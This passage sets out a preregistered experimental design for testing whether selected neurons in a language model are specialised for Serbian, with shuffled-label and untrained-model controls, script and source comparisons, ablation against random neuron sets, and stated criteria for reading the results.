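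Researchers would run the entropy, margin and mean-difference rules with fixed cut-offs. They would repeat each rule with labels shuffled by article, with labels that separate news from encyclopedia articles, and on an untrained copy of the model. On the final part of the data, they would record each selected neuron's activation probability for every combination of language, script and source. They would then remove the selected neurons and compare the damage with that from removing 100 random sets of neurons, matched by layer, activity and size of disturbance.

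The criteria have to be public before the measurements begin. A reasonable threshold for a Serbian neuron is an activation probability at least 10 points higher on Serbian than on each comparison language, in both scripts and both sources. The researchers could then commit to the following readings:

- If the number of selected neurons lies within the range from shuffled labels, or the untrained copy yields about as many, the selection rule has created most of the apparent selectivity.
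- If far more neurons pass than with shuffled labels, but most of them respond differently to the same Serbian sentence in the other script, the structure is real and the name is wrong. Removing neurons that prefer Cyrillic should then also hurt Bulgarian and Macedonian.
- If the preference for Serbian holds in both scripts, but random mixtures of neurons score as high as the neurons themselves and a direction across the whole layer controls Serbian more precisely, the single neuron is the wrong unit.
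- If most of the neurons meet the 10-point threshold, score higher than random mixtures, and cause more damage to Serbian in both scripts than to any comparison language and more than all 100 random sets do, they are specialised for Serbian.
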